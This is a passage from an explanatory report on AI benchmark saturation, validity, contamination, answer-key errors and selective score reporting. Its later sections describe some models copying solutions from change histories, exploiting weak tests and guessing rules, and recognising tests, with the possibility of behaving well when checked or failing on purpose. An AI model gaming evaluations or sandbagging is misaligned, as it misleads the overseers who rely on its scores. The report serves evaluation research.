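| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | under 0.01 (very low) | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | under 0.01 (very low) | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | under 0.01 (very low) | 8.7 |

Neither version of the categories fits the definition of saturation well. If five models are equally able and their errors are independent, the gap between first and fifth will still average about 1.6 ordinary standard errors by chance. The gap has to exceed about 2.7 to be good evidence of a real difference. The gap of 1.56 between 92% and 90% is therefore about what chance alone would produce on average, so the label "low" is misleading. The version with the square root has the opposite problem. Scores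 of 92% and 88% on 1,000 questions are 3.0 ordinary standard errors apart, which is probably a real difference, yet the index is 0.75, or "high".

By the threshold of 2.7, LiveBench and Math-500 can't separate their first and fifth models, LiveCodeBench barely can, and the other two clearly can. Comparing models question by question, as Miller recommends, would often detect smaller differences, but it requires each model's individual answers.

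The count of 29 therefore shows only that the top five scores are close together, by a generous standard, on about half of these benchmarks. Using ordinary standard errors would probably reduce the number of benchmarks on which the first and fifth models can't be distinguished.

The 29 also include stagnated benchmarks, because the formula uses the best score so far as an approximation of the ceiling. It would rate *FrontierMath Erdős* as highly saturated, with an index of about 0.78, although 66 of its 68 problems are unsolved. It would give Tier 4 of FrontierMath a low index, about 0.18, because the five scores that OpenAI lists range from 73.2% to 97.6%. Epoch AI still had good reason to call Tier 4 saturated, because a future model can beat GPT-6 Astra by only one problem, however much better it is.

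### Age, length and secrecy

Older benchmarks are somewhat more likely to be saturated. Of those released in the two years before the study, 42.9% had an index of at least 0.7, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference alone is not statistically significant, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when Akhtar and colleagues analysed many factors together. The high rate among new benchmarks suggests that many lose much of their ability to distinguish the leading models within two years.

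The other consistent predictor was length. Larger tests were less saturated, but partly because of how the index is calculated. If the scores of 92% and 90% came from 100,000 questions instead of 1,000, $S$ would fall from 0.93 to 0.46 without any change in the models. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that larger benchmarks stay useful for longer. The advice to make benchmarks larger is still sound, because longer tests measure small differences more precisely.

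Several common precautions made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks with expert-written questions seemed to last longer than others of similar age. The study's examples include ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but recent models have since almost solved its first version.

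Private benchmarks did no better than public ones at avoiding saturation, which is surprising because developers can't easily train on questions they haven't seen. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. If two of the four were saturated, for instance, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%.

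FrontierMath is more informative about the limits of secrecy. Epoch has published only 12 of the benchmark's 338 problems, and models still solved nearly all of Tier 4. OpenAI had special access because it funded the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the original version, while Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. If access had helped much, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. Secrecy can prevent a model from recalling the answers, but the benchmark will still saturate when models learn to solve problems of that kind.

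### The cost of replacing questions

Esposito and Zhang argue that saturation will become more expensive to repair as AI improves. In their economic model, a benchmark's usefulness, $B$, is the sum of what its questions contribute:

$$B = \sum_j \omega_j \, \phi(\theta_j - c)(1 - z_j)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the difficulty of question $j$, $c$ is the ability of the best models, and $\omega_j$ is the weight that the benchmark gives the question. The function $\phi$ is highest when difficulty and ability are equal, and falls as the gap between them grows. The term $z_j$ runs from 0 to 1 and represents how far contamination or targeted training has spoiled the question. The random error in a benchmark score is proportional to $1/B$.

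Telling two models apart takes far more questions when the questions are very easy or very hard for them. Suppose one model's odds of answering any question correctly are 1.5 times another's. On questions that the weaker model gets right half the time, the stronger one will be right 60% of the time. An evaluator would need about 380 such questions to detect the difference four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the weaker model gets 98% right, the stronger one will get 98.7%, and the evaluator would need about 6,000 questions. If the weaker model gets 2% right, the stronger one will get about 3%, and the evaluator would need about 4,000.

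As models improve, $c$ rises and more of a benchmark's questions become too easy. Its owners have to replace them with questions near the limit of what models can now do. Esposito and Zhang think few people can write these, because a question writer needs deep knowledge of a subject, an understanding of how current models fail, and an answer that other experts will accept. They assume that the cost of a question rises at an increasing rate with its difficulty. If so, each further gain in AI ability adds more to the cost of keeping a benchmark useful than the last one did. They also expect companies to spend too little on public benchmarks, since much of the benefit goes to others.

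The rising cost is an assumption of the model, not a result. Esposito and Zhang support it with pay data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. They earned more per hour on AI training and evaluation tasks than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This is reasonable evidence that difficult evaluation work pays more, but the data don't show how the cost of writing benchmark questions changes as models improve. The data also come from micro1, which supplies experts for this kind of work and so benefits from the belief that such experts are scarce.

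Research mathematics provides some evidence that hard tests are expensive to run, and some that they need not be. In October 2026 First Proof (2026) had thirty expert reviewers spend two days grading five AI systems on only ten problems. Each problem was solved correctly by at least one system, leaving aside faults in exposition and citation, so even this expensive test may soon fail to separate the best systems. *FrontierMath Erdős* avoids much of the expense. Bloom selected its problems from 652 open ones on a public website, and the proof checker Lean grades the answers. The main running cost is computation, limited to $300 per problem, or about $20,000 for each model tested.

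Few fields have a ready supply of hard unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check. In law or medicine, experts would have to write the cases and agree on the answers, so Esposito and Zhang's prediction is more plausible there. AI research may be becoming a similar case. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), describes these abilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

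Esposito and Zhang call $B$ the benchmark's validity, which is an unusual use of the word. $B$ measures only how well the questions separate the best models, and a test of the wrong ability can separate them too. A basic medication safety test on which every good model scores 100% could still be valid evidence that they all know the basic rules. Esposito and Zhang's model has a separate term for systematic bias, which covers tests that measure the wrong thing, but writing harder questions wouldn't necessarily reduce that bias.

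### When a task is solved

Saturation can be good news. Akhtar and colleagues say that near-perfect scores may show real mastery if a benchmark is well designed and tests a clearly defined ability. FrontierMath's Tier 4 is close to such a case. A model that solves 40 of its 41 private problems can very probably solve most others of the same kind, which are difficult but have a definite answer that a program can check. That doesn't mean the model can settle open questions, which are very different problems and on which GPT-6 Astra scored 3% in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

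When a benchmark saturates because models have mastered the skill it tests, developers lose little, since there is not much left to improve. They can still use the benchmark to check smaller, cheaper models or to make sure that a new version hasn't lost the skill. Saturation hinders progress more when models still fail in ways the test doesn't cover.

Models that have mastered a task can still differ in ways that matter to users. On Math-500, a set of competition problems, the top model in the study scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%, or four mistakes against nine. If those error rates are accurate, the fifth model is wrong more than twice as often, which would matter to a company that relies on it for millions of calculations. Reliably detecting this difference would take about 2,000 questions instead of 500, and an answer key with an error rate well below 1%.

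## What would show that a benchmark measures what it claims to?

Even a benchmark that clearly separates the best models may be measuring the wrong ability. Most of the methods AI researchers use to check this come from psychology.

### Treating a test as a hypothesis

A test can be easy to check when it has a criterion, an outcome that the tester cares about and can measure separately. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) give the example of an employer who tests job applicants with wooden blocks and cares only whether the scores predict good work. A psychologist who wants to measure anxiety has no such outcome. A psychiatrist's rating might serve as one, but it may be no more accurate than the test.

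Cronbach and Meehl proposed treating "this test measures anxiety" as a scientific hypothesis and working out what else should be true if it is correct. Suppose students' scores correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure either anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, high scorers should also seem tense to their friends, and scores should have little to do with career plans. Each confirmed prediction makes the anxiety interpretation more credible, especially if the predictions concern very different kinds of behaviour. A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the fault could lie in the test, the theory of anxiety or the experiment.

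A test can become more trustworthy than the evidence that first supported it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of touch. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch and fitted into a theory of heat, so they became the standard. Similarly, a benchmark could become more trustworthy than the human graders who first checked it.

Messick (1995) argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of the interpretation of a score, not of the test. An MMLU score of 90% can be strong evidence that a model will do well on other multiple-choice exams but weak evidence that it can advise patients. Whether MMLU is valid therefore depends on what one concludes from the score.

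Messick describes two main threats to an interpretation of test scores. The test may be too narrow and miss important parts of the construct, or the scores may depend on something irrelevant to it. A history test written in difficult prose gives poor readers scores that understate their knowledge of history, while accidental clues in the answer options inflate scores. What counts as irrelevant depends on the interpretation. If an archive uses the history test to choose staff who will have to read difficult documents, the test should reward reading skill.

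### MMLU and five kinds of evidence

Suppose someone takes a high MMLU score as evidence of broad knowledge and understanding. Content evidence concerns whether the questions represent the whole of that construct. Ideally, a designer defines all the relevant questions and samples from them systematically. MMLU covers a wide range of 57 subjects, but nobody has a list of everything there is to know, and exams leave out most practical know-how. Multiple-choice questions also represent understanding less well than knowledge. A model would get the same mark on the question about American GDP per capita in 1850 whether it recalled the figure or ruled out implausible ones.

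Criterion evidence comes from comparing scores with an outcome that matters to the user. A law firm could ask its lawyers to grade several models' answers to clients' questions, then check whether the models with higher MMLU scores gave better answers. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, used the abstract algebra, formal logic and college mathematics questions from a corrected version of MMLU. Scores on these questions predicted how well models could follow a story in which a character believes something false. Knowledge of algebra is unlikely to explain this, so the questions probably reflect some broader ability as well.

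Convergent evidence is agreement between tests of the same construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that scores on MATH, FrontierMath and AIME should rise and fall together to some degree if all three measure mathematical reasoning. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between tests of different constructs. Both are necessary, because we would learn little from a test about the construct it is meant to measure if its scores agreed equally well with those of every other test.

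Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for convergent and discriminant evidence by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including MMLU. They dropped eight benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems and compared how the rest ranked the models. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as knowledge, generally agreed. But knowledge benchmarks often agreed just as closely with reasoning benchmarks, so the discriminant evidence was poor.

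They then looked at individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they estimated either one ability per model or a separate ability for each benchmark, and used the estimates to predict answers that they had held back. They measured the accuracy of these predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two benchmarks measure different things, estimating two abilities should improve the predictions:

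| Pair of benchmarks | Average improvement from estimating two abilities |
|---|---|
| Both test knowledge | 0.002 |
| One tests knowledge, the other reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both test reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both test refusal of harmful requests | 0.021 |
| One tests refusal of harmful requests, the other wrongful refusal of harmless ones | 0.062 |

The last row shows a clear difference. By comparison, a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark are more alike than two reasoning benchmarks are. But two knowledge benchmarks are even more alike, so knowledge benchmarks may still have something in common that reasoning benchmarks lack.

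Poor discriminant evidence doesn't prove that knowledge and reasoning are the same. Height and vocabulary rise together in children because both increase with age. Similarly, larger, better-trained models may both know more and reason better. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. An experiment could help separate knowledge from reasoning. If MMLU mainly measures knowledge, giving a model a search engine should raise its MMLU score considerably but barely affect its score on logic puzzles that contain all the necessary information.

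Two benchmarks can also agree merely because they share a format. Desai and colleagues found that a shared format, such as multiple choice or grading by an AI judge, predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared construct did. Agreement between MMLU and a knowledge test with written answers would therefore be more convincing than agreement between MMLU and another multiple-choice test.

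Consequential evidence concerns what happens when people act on the scores. For Messick, harm counts against validity only if it results from a flaw in the measurement. A developer may lose customers because its model scores badly on MMLU, but that doesn't count against the test if the model does know less. Harm to patients would count against it if a hospital bought the top-scoring model to advise them and the model did so badly because MMLU never tested conversation.

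BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, shows how such a mistake could happen. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it is careless. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Those other bias benchmarks often give conflicting results, so they are an unreliable standard. Still, companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias in new models, and they could mistake better reasoning for less prejudice.

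### How often designers provide the evidence

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers to find out what evidence benchmark designers usually offer. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed them to 522. A team of 29 experts then read those papers, rejected 77 and answered a standard set of questions about the rest.

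They found that 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, has no agreed meaning. Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition. Some evidence of validity was offered by 53.4%, and 35.2% compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, the minimum for convergent evidence. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Readily available datasets supplied all the questions for 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the questions for another 27.0%. As mentioned earlier, only 16% used statistical tests.

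These percentages are approximate. Two experts read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means they gave the same answer about 76% of the time. The review omits benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. It also records only what designers wrote, so a benchmark could be valid for its purpose even if its paper never argued that it was.

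Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to designers:

1. Define the ability precisely, state what the definition excludes, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that ability, for example by checking whether the required answer format lowers scores.
3. Choose questions that represent the full range of relevant tasks.
4. Explain the limitations of any data taken from older tests.
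5. Prepare for contamination, partly by holding some questions back.
6. Report uncertainty and use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse mistakes to see whether models lack the ability or fail for some other reason.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability, with reference to real uses and similar tests.

They apply this list to GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. Its designers say that the problems require reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues suggest measuring how much each contributes. Because a model can reason correctly but make an arithmetic mistake, they also suggest accepting a mathematical expression as the answer and having the scoring program calculate the result. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of solving school mathematics problems, but less clearly valid as a test of logical reasoning.

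### The museum of everything

The most ambitious interpretation of a benchmark score is that it shows general ability. Raji and colleagues compare benchmarks that encourage this reading to a museum in a 1974 *Sesame Street* storybook that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. Grover walks through rooms of carrots and of things you find on a wall, then opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

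The collections behind well-known benchmarks were nearly as haphazard. GLUE's designers wanted to test general language understanding, so they asked colleagues to suggest tasks. They received 30 suggestions and eliminated many for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward formats. The remaining tasks included little on negation or on what speakers imply without saying it. One of ImageNet's creators described it as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects", but 45% of its images came from the United States and about 1% from China. Raji and colleagues don't think adding more tasks would solve the problem.

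A finite test can be representative if it samples at random from a known population, as a poll of 1,000 people does with a country's voters. No complete list exists of the tasks that make up general ability, so a benchmark can't sample them in the same way. This is a strong argument against relying on content evidence, however many tasks a benchmark contains.

Another approach is Cronbach and Meehl's method, which doesn't require a complete list of tasks. If scores on very different tests rise together and predict success on new kinds of task, that is some evidence of a general ability. The overlap between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks fits this pattern, although success on new kinds of task would be much stronger evidence. Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks for specific tasks in a known setting. To study broader abilities, they suggest methods such as analysing errors, auditing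 systems for harm and removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

### Prediction without a construct

A benchmark can reasonably be defended as a useful predictor even if it doesn't measure a construct. The employer's block test is useful if it picks good workers, and ImageNet was useful because its rankings held up on new images. But a claim about prediction needs evidence, just as a claim about ability does. The scores should predict a separately measured outcome for models that weren't used to establish the relationship, and do so better than simpler information such as a model's size.

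Gevers and Daelemans applied these standards to four popular benchmarks of common sense. They tested 23 open models from six families on the benchmarks and on eight other tasks that should require common sense, including recognising sarcasm and judging whether a story is physically plausible. Some benchmark scores predicted scores on the other tasks well. For example, scores on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with scores on the false-belief stories.

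Most of the other results were much weaker. On average, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six positions, compared with about 7.7 for two random orderings of 23 models, so the benchmarks were often poor guides to which model to choose. When Gevers and Daelemans predicted results for a family of models they had left out, adding the benchmark scores to model size and other tests explained up to 48% of the variation on false beliefs and 45% on physical plausibility. For sarcasm, the predictions were worse than guessing the average. Removing problems such as ambiguous questions from the benchmarks did not reliably improve their predictions of task results.

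The study probably understates how well the benchmarks predict performance on the tasks, because some tasks had very few questions. One had only 31, which gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points for a model that gets half of them right, and noise of that size weakens correlations. The tasks were also tests, so they can't show whether the benchmarks predict performance in actual use.

Designers can also build a benchmark to predict a chosen outcome. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) describes a method that weights a benchmark's questions so that its ranking of models matches people's preferences. The scores could be more useful for choosing a chatbot, but they would also reflect any tendency people have to prefer answers that merely sound good.

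Predicting scores on other benchmarks is much easier than predicting performance outside them, and it is weaker evidence that a benchmark measures what it claims to. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks to show that a few tests can predict many of a model's other results. It also warns that a poorly constructed benchmark is "faithfully predicted as such", meaning that the predicted scores reproduce the benchmark's flaws.

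Cronbach and Meehl note that counsellors often have to use a test to predict how someone will behave in a situation no study has covered, and for that they need some idea of what the test measures. People who put AI models to new uses are in the same position. Coaching can also make a test's predictions less accurate than they used to be. The test remains a good measure if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, but not if it improves only the scores. AI developers coach their models intensively, so anyone who relies on a benchmark's predictions needs to check them again once developers start training for it.

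### Publishing every answer

Many of these checks need the result for each question, which evaluators usually have but rarely publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish the questions, test conditions, responses and individual scores in a standard format whenever the law and ethics allow. It introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

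One of their examples is a simple deduction test from the bAbI collection. A typical question says that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When they grouped the questions by which models answered them correctly, the groups largely matched the animal in the answer. In one group the answer was always "sheep", and in another it was almost always "wolf", a pattern the average score would not have revealed. A model that deduced the answers should do equally well with any animal. The models therefore seem to differ on this test partly in their tendency to name particular animals, perhaps because people often describe wolves as frightening.

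The paper also reports, for 567 MMLU questions, the correlation between answering a question correctly and scoring well on the rest. It was 0.84 for one question, but close to zero or negative for some others. A negative value means that better models tend to do worse on the question, which is a good reason to check it for ambiguity or a wrong answer in the key. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the benchmark, the main differences between models seemed to follow types of thinking, such as multi-step calculation, more than academic subjects. That fits its designers' aim of demanding more reasoning, but it makes the score harder to treat as a measure of knowledge.

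Published questions can end up in training data, which is why Epoch AI keeps nearly all of FrontierMath secret. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that developers can filter out questions they know about, and that outsiders can use the released data to investigate suspected contamination. But filtering depends on the developers' cooperation. The proposal also allows evaluators to hold some questions back, restrict access to approved researchers, or publish after a delay.

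Another compromise would be to publish a table of which models got which numbered questions right, without the questions. Outsiders could then compare models question by question, as Miller recommends, and find questions on which better models do worse. They could even discover the groups in the bAbI test, but they couldn't see that the groups matched animals, so someone they trusted would still have to read the questions. Publishing the questions later avoids that problem, although it may reveal a flaw only after people have acted on the scores. This would work best for benchmarks such as LiveBench that regularly replace their questions, since they could publish each old set in full with little harm.

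## How do benchmark scores mislead in practice?

Most benchmarks stay in use for years after their questions and answers reach the internet, where developers collect training text. Scores can then be too high because models have memorized the answers. Errors in the answer key can also make scores too low. Companies choose which scores to publish, and some models score well through shortcuts, without doing the task.

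### Questions a model has already seen

An early way to detect contamination was to write new problems in the style of a familiar test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that closely imitate GSM8K. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the new problem 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

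Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every model size. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text also tended to show larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues think these models could reason well enough to solve the problems without relying on memory. That would explain why Mistral's largest model showed no drop although its smaller ones did, since the company is unlikely to have removed GSM8K's text from the training data for only one of them.

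More recent evidence of contamination is more direct. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them continue writing after their answer. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash reproduced the misspelling "examble" from HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A question counted as leaked only if the model's output matched its full text, any answer options and the reference answer.

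| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when leaked questions are marked wrong. The recitations are convincing evidence that it saw the tests in training, but the last column probably exaggerates how much this helped, because ERNIE might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. On GSM8K, it scored 91.2% overall. Only 19.9% of the questions were unleaked, and it got about 86% of those right (17.2% of the whole test). The same calculation for OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, gives 97% on unleaked questions, compared with 98.6% overall. Either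 memorization added only a few points, or ERNIE had also seen questions that it didn't recite. Testing it on new questions, as Zhang and colleagues did, could show which explanation is right.

Altered tasks give a rough idea of how much memory raises coding agents' scores. MaxxBench makes small changes to 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a software benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison between original and altered tasks and found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the altered tasks may be somewhat harder, as the rebuilt ImageNet test probably was.

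Kimi K3.1 Pro's output also included rules that appear only in a test's hidden checks. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges used by the hidden checks. During normal work, it stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on one. An AI judge identified these cases, and some may be good guesses, since singers' ranges are fairly standard. But the increase over its predecessor is a reason to suspect that the newer model had been exposed to the checks.

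### Wrong answer keys

When a benchmark's answer key is wrong, models lose marks for correct answers. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, such as a wrong key, two correct options or missing information. They had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. In virology, the experts found errors in 57% of the questions they checked.

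Removing the faulty virology questions raised the leading models' scores from 55–60% to 86–93%, a change much too large to be chance. Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th place to first, but that change in rank is weaker evidence, because only 43 questions remained and a single answer separated a score of 93% from one of 91%. Anyone who relied on the original test would have concluded that these models knew little virology.

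Errors in a benchmark can also reveal contamination. In law and formal logic, some models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. A model that worked out its answers should rarely match a wrong key, so Gema and colleagues suspect that these models had memorised the key.

Keeping only the questions that models fail can raise a hard benchmark's error rate. According to Wohnig and colleagues, the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five models all failed. Suppose experts submit 100 questions, five of which have wrong answer keys, and the models all fail the same 20% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 19 sound questions and probably all five faulty ones, because a correct answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. The error rate then rises from 5% to about 21%. Wohnig and colleagues add that the filter is unfair to the five models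 because it removes every question that any of them could answer.

For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam with help from experts and AI models. They approved 668 without changes, repaired 1,143 and marked the remaining 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose text or answer had been wrong. If scores on the other questions barely changed, roughly a quarter of the questions compared must have had such an error. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, so ideally an organisation without a model to promote would confirm the repairs. But FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, made a similar estimate in 2025, finding that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers to the exam's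 text-only chemistry and biology questions.

The early results still mean something despite an error rate of a quarter, since a model that scored under 10% in January 2025 also failed most of the questions without errors. Errors matter more as scores rise, because they make up a growing share of the apparent failures.

### Choosing which scores to publish

Chatbot Arena ranks models by votes. A user asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

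Luck inflates the highest of many ratings, as when the developer in the earlier example tests twenty versions of a model and publishes the top score. Votes cast after the release could gradually correct the inflation if they replaced the earlier votes or greatly outnumbered them.

The Arena's organisers replied that every developer was welcome to submit more models, and that the system was not unfair just because some companies tested more versions than others. This answers the complaint about favouritism better than the complaint about accuracy, because all the ratings would be too high if every company published only the best of 27 results. Singh, Nan and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. A company with more of this data can better train its models to suit voters'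 tastes.

Companies can also choose the conditions of a test. In September 2026, published results suggested that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was better at agentic coding than GPT-6 and far better than Claude Fable 5.1. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, warns that companies often publish such results with very little information about the harness, prompts and tools, so the models being compared may have been tested under different conditions.

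Some tests are entirely private. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI gave no scores for other companies' models and did not explain what the test contained or how it was checked. The result may be accurate, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it or run a rival's model on the same test.

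### Answers that exploit the scoring

An automatic test can pass an answer that shouldn't count as a solution. In SWE-bench Pro, models make changes to real software projects, and the test only runs the finished code, so a copied solution can pass just as an original one can. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, found that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, and it dropped the benchmark from its rankings.

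Tests can also check too little, which lets a model pass with an incomplete solution, whether or not it is trying to cheat. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software engineers identified this as the most common fault in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks.

Developers can also exploit a scoring rule. Many multiple-choice tests don't penalize wrong answers, so a model gains by guessing when it doesn't know. A model that knows 60 of 100 answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 70. But a doctor using a model needs to know when it is unsure. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, note that always guessing can raise a model's score on medical questions while making it worse at supporting clinical decisions.

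### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts as one or the other. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92. Because the models were asked to identify tests, these scores don't measure how often they notice one unprompted. According to Kapoor and colleagues, leading models increasingly recognise tests and may change their behaviour when they do.

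When a model recognises that it is being tested, the effect on its score depends on what the test is for. In a safety test, a model may behave well because it expects someone to check, so a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Kapoor and colleagues consider recognition less of a problem for tests of ability, because a model that completes a difficult task must be able to do it. This reasoning holds for successes, but a failure is harder to interpret if the model might have recognised the test and done badly on purpose.

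### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has had several of these failures. OpenAI helped create the benchmark, promoted it and later abandoned it, explaining its reasons at each stage.

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses bug reports and feature requests that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. The model receives the report or request, along with the code as it was before the developers' change, and writes its own solution. The solution must pass all the hidden tests, which check that the problem is gone and that the rest of the software still works.

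Many of these tests were unfair. One required a warning worded exactly as the project's developers had agreed in a discussion the model couldn't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks. Three people examined each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for the new benchmark. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on it, compared with 16% on the original.

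By August 2025 the best score had reached 74.9%, but over the next six months it rose only to 80.9%. OpenAI investigated whether the slowdown came from the models or the test, and published its findings in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

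- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task didn't mention. One test expected a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to these difficult tasks and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%, and the leading models were already within three points of that limit. Most of the remaining room for improvement was in tasks that a good programmer could fail.

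OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the solution and tried different ways to draw it out of the other model, and another AI judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the exact code change.

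Unfair tests made prior knowledge of the tasks more valuable. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the correct guess that the option was added around version 4.1 of the software. A programmer who relied on the description would probably fail, while a model that remembered the later version could pass. Above a certain score, further gains could therefore reflect memory more than skill. OpenAI's examples show that the models had seen some solutions, but not how many points this added to their scores.

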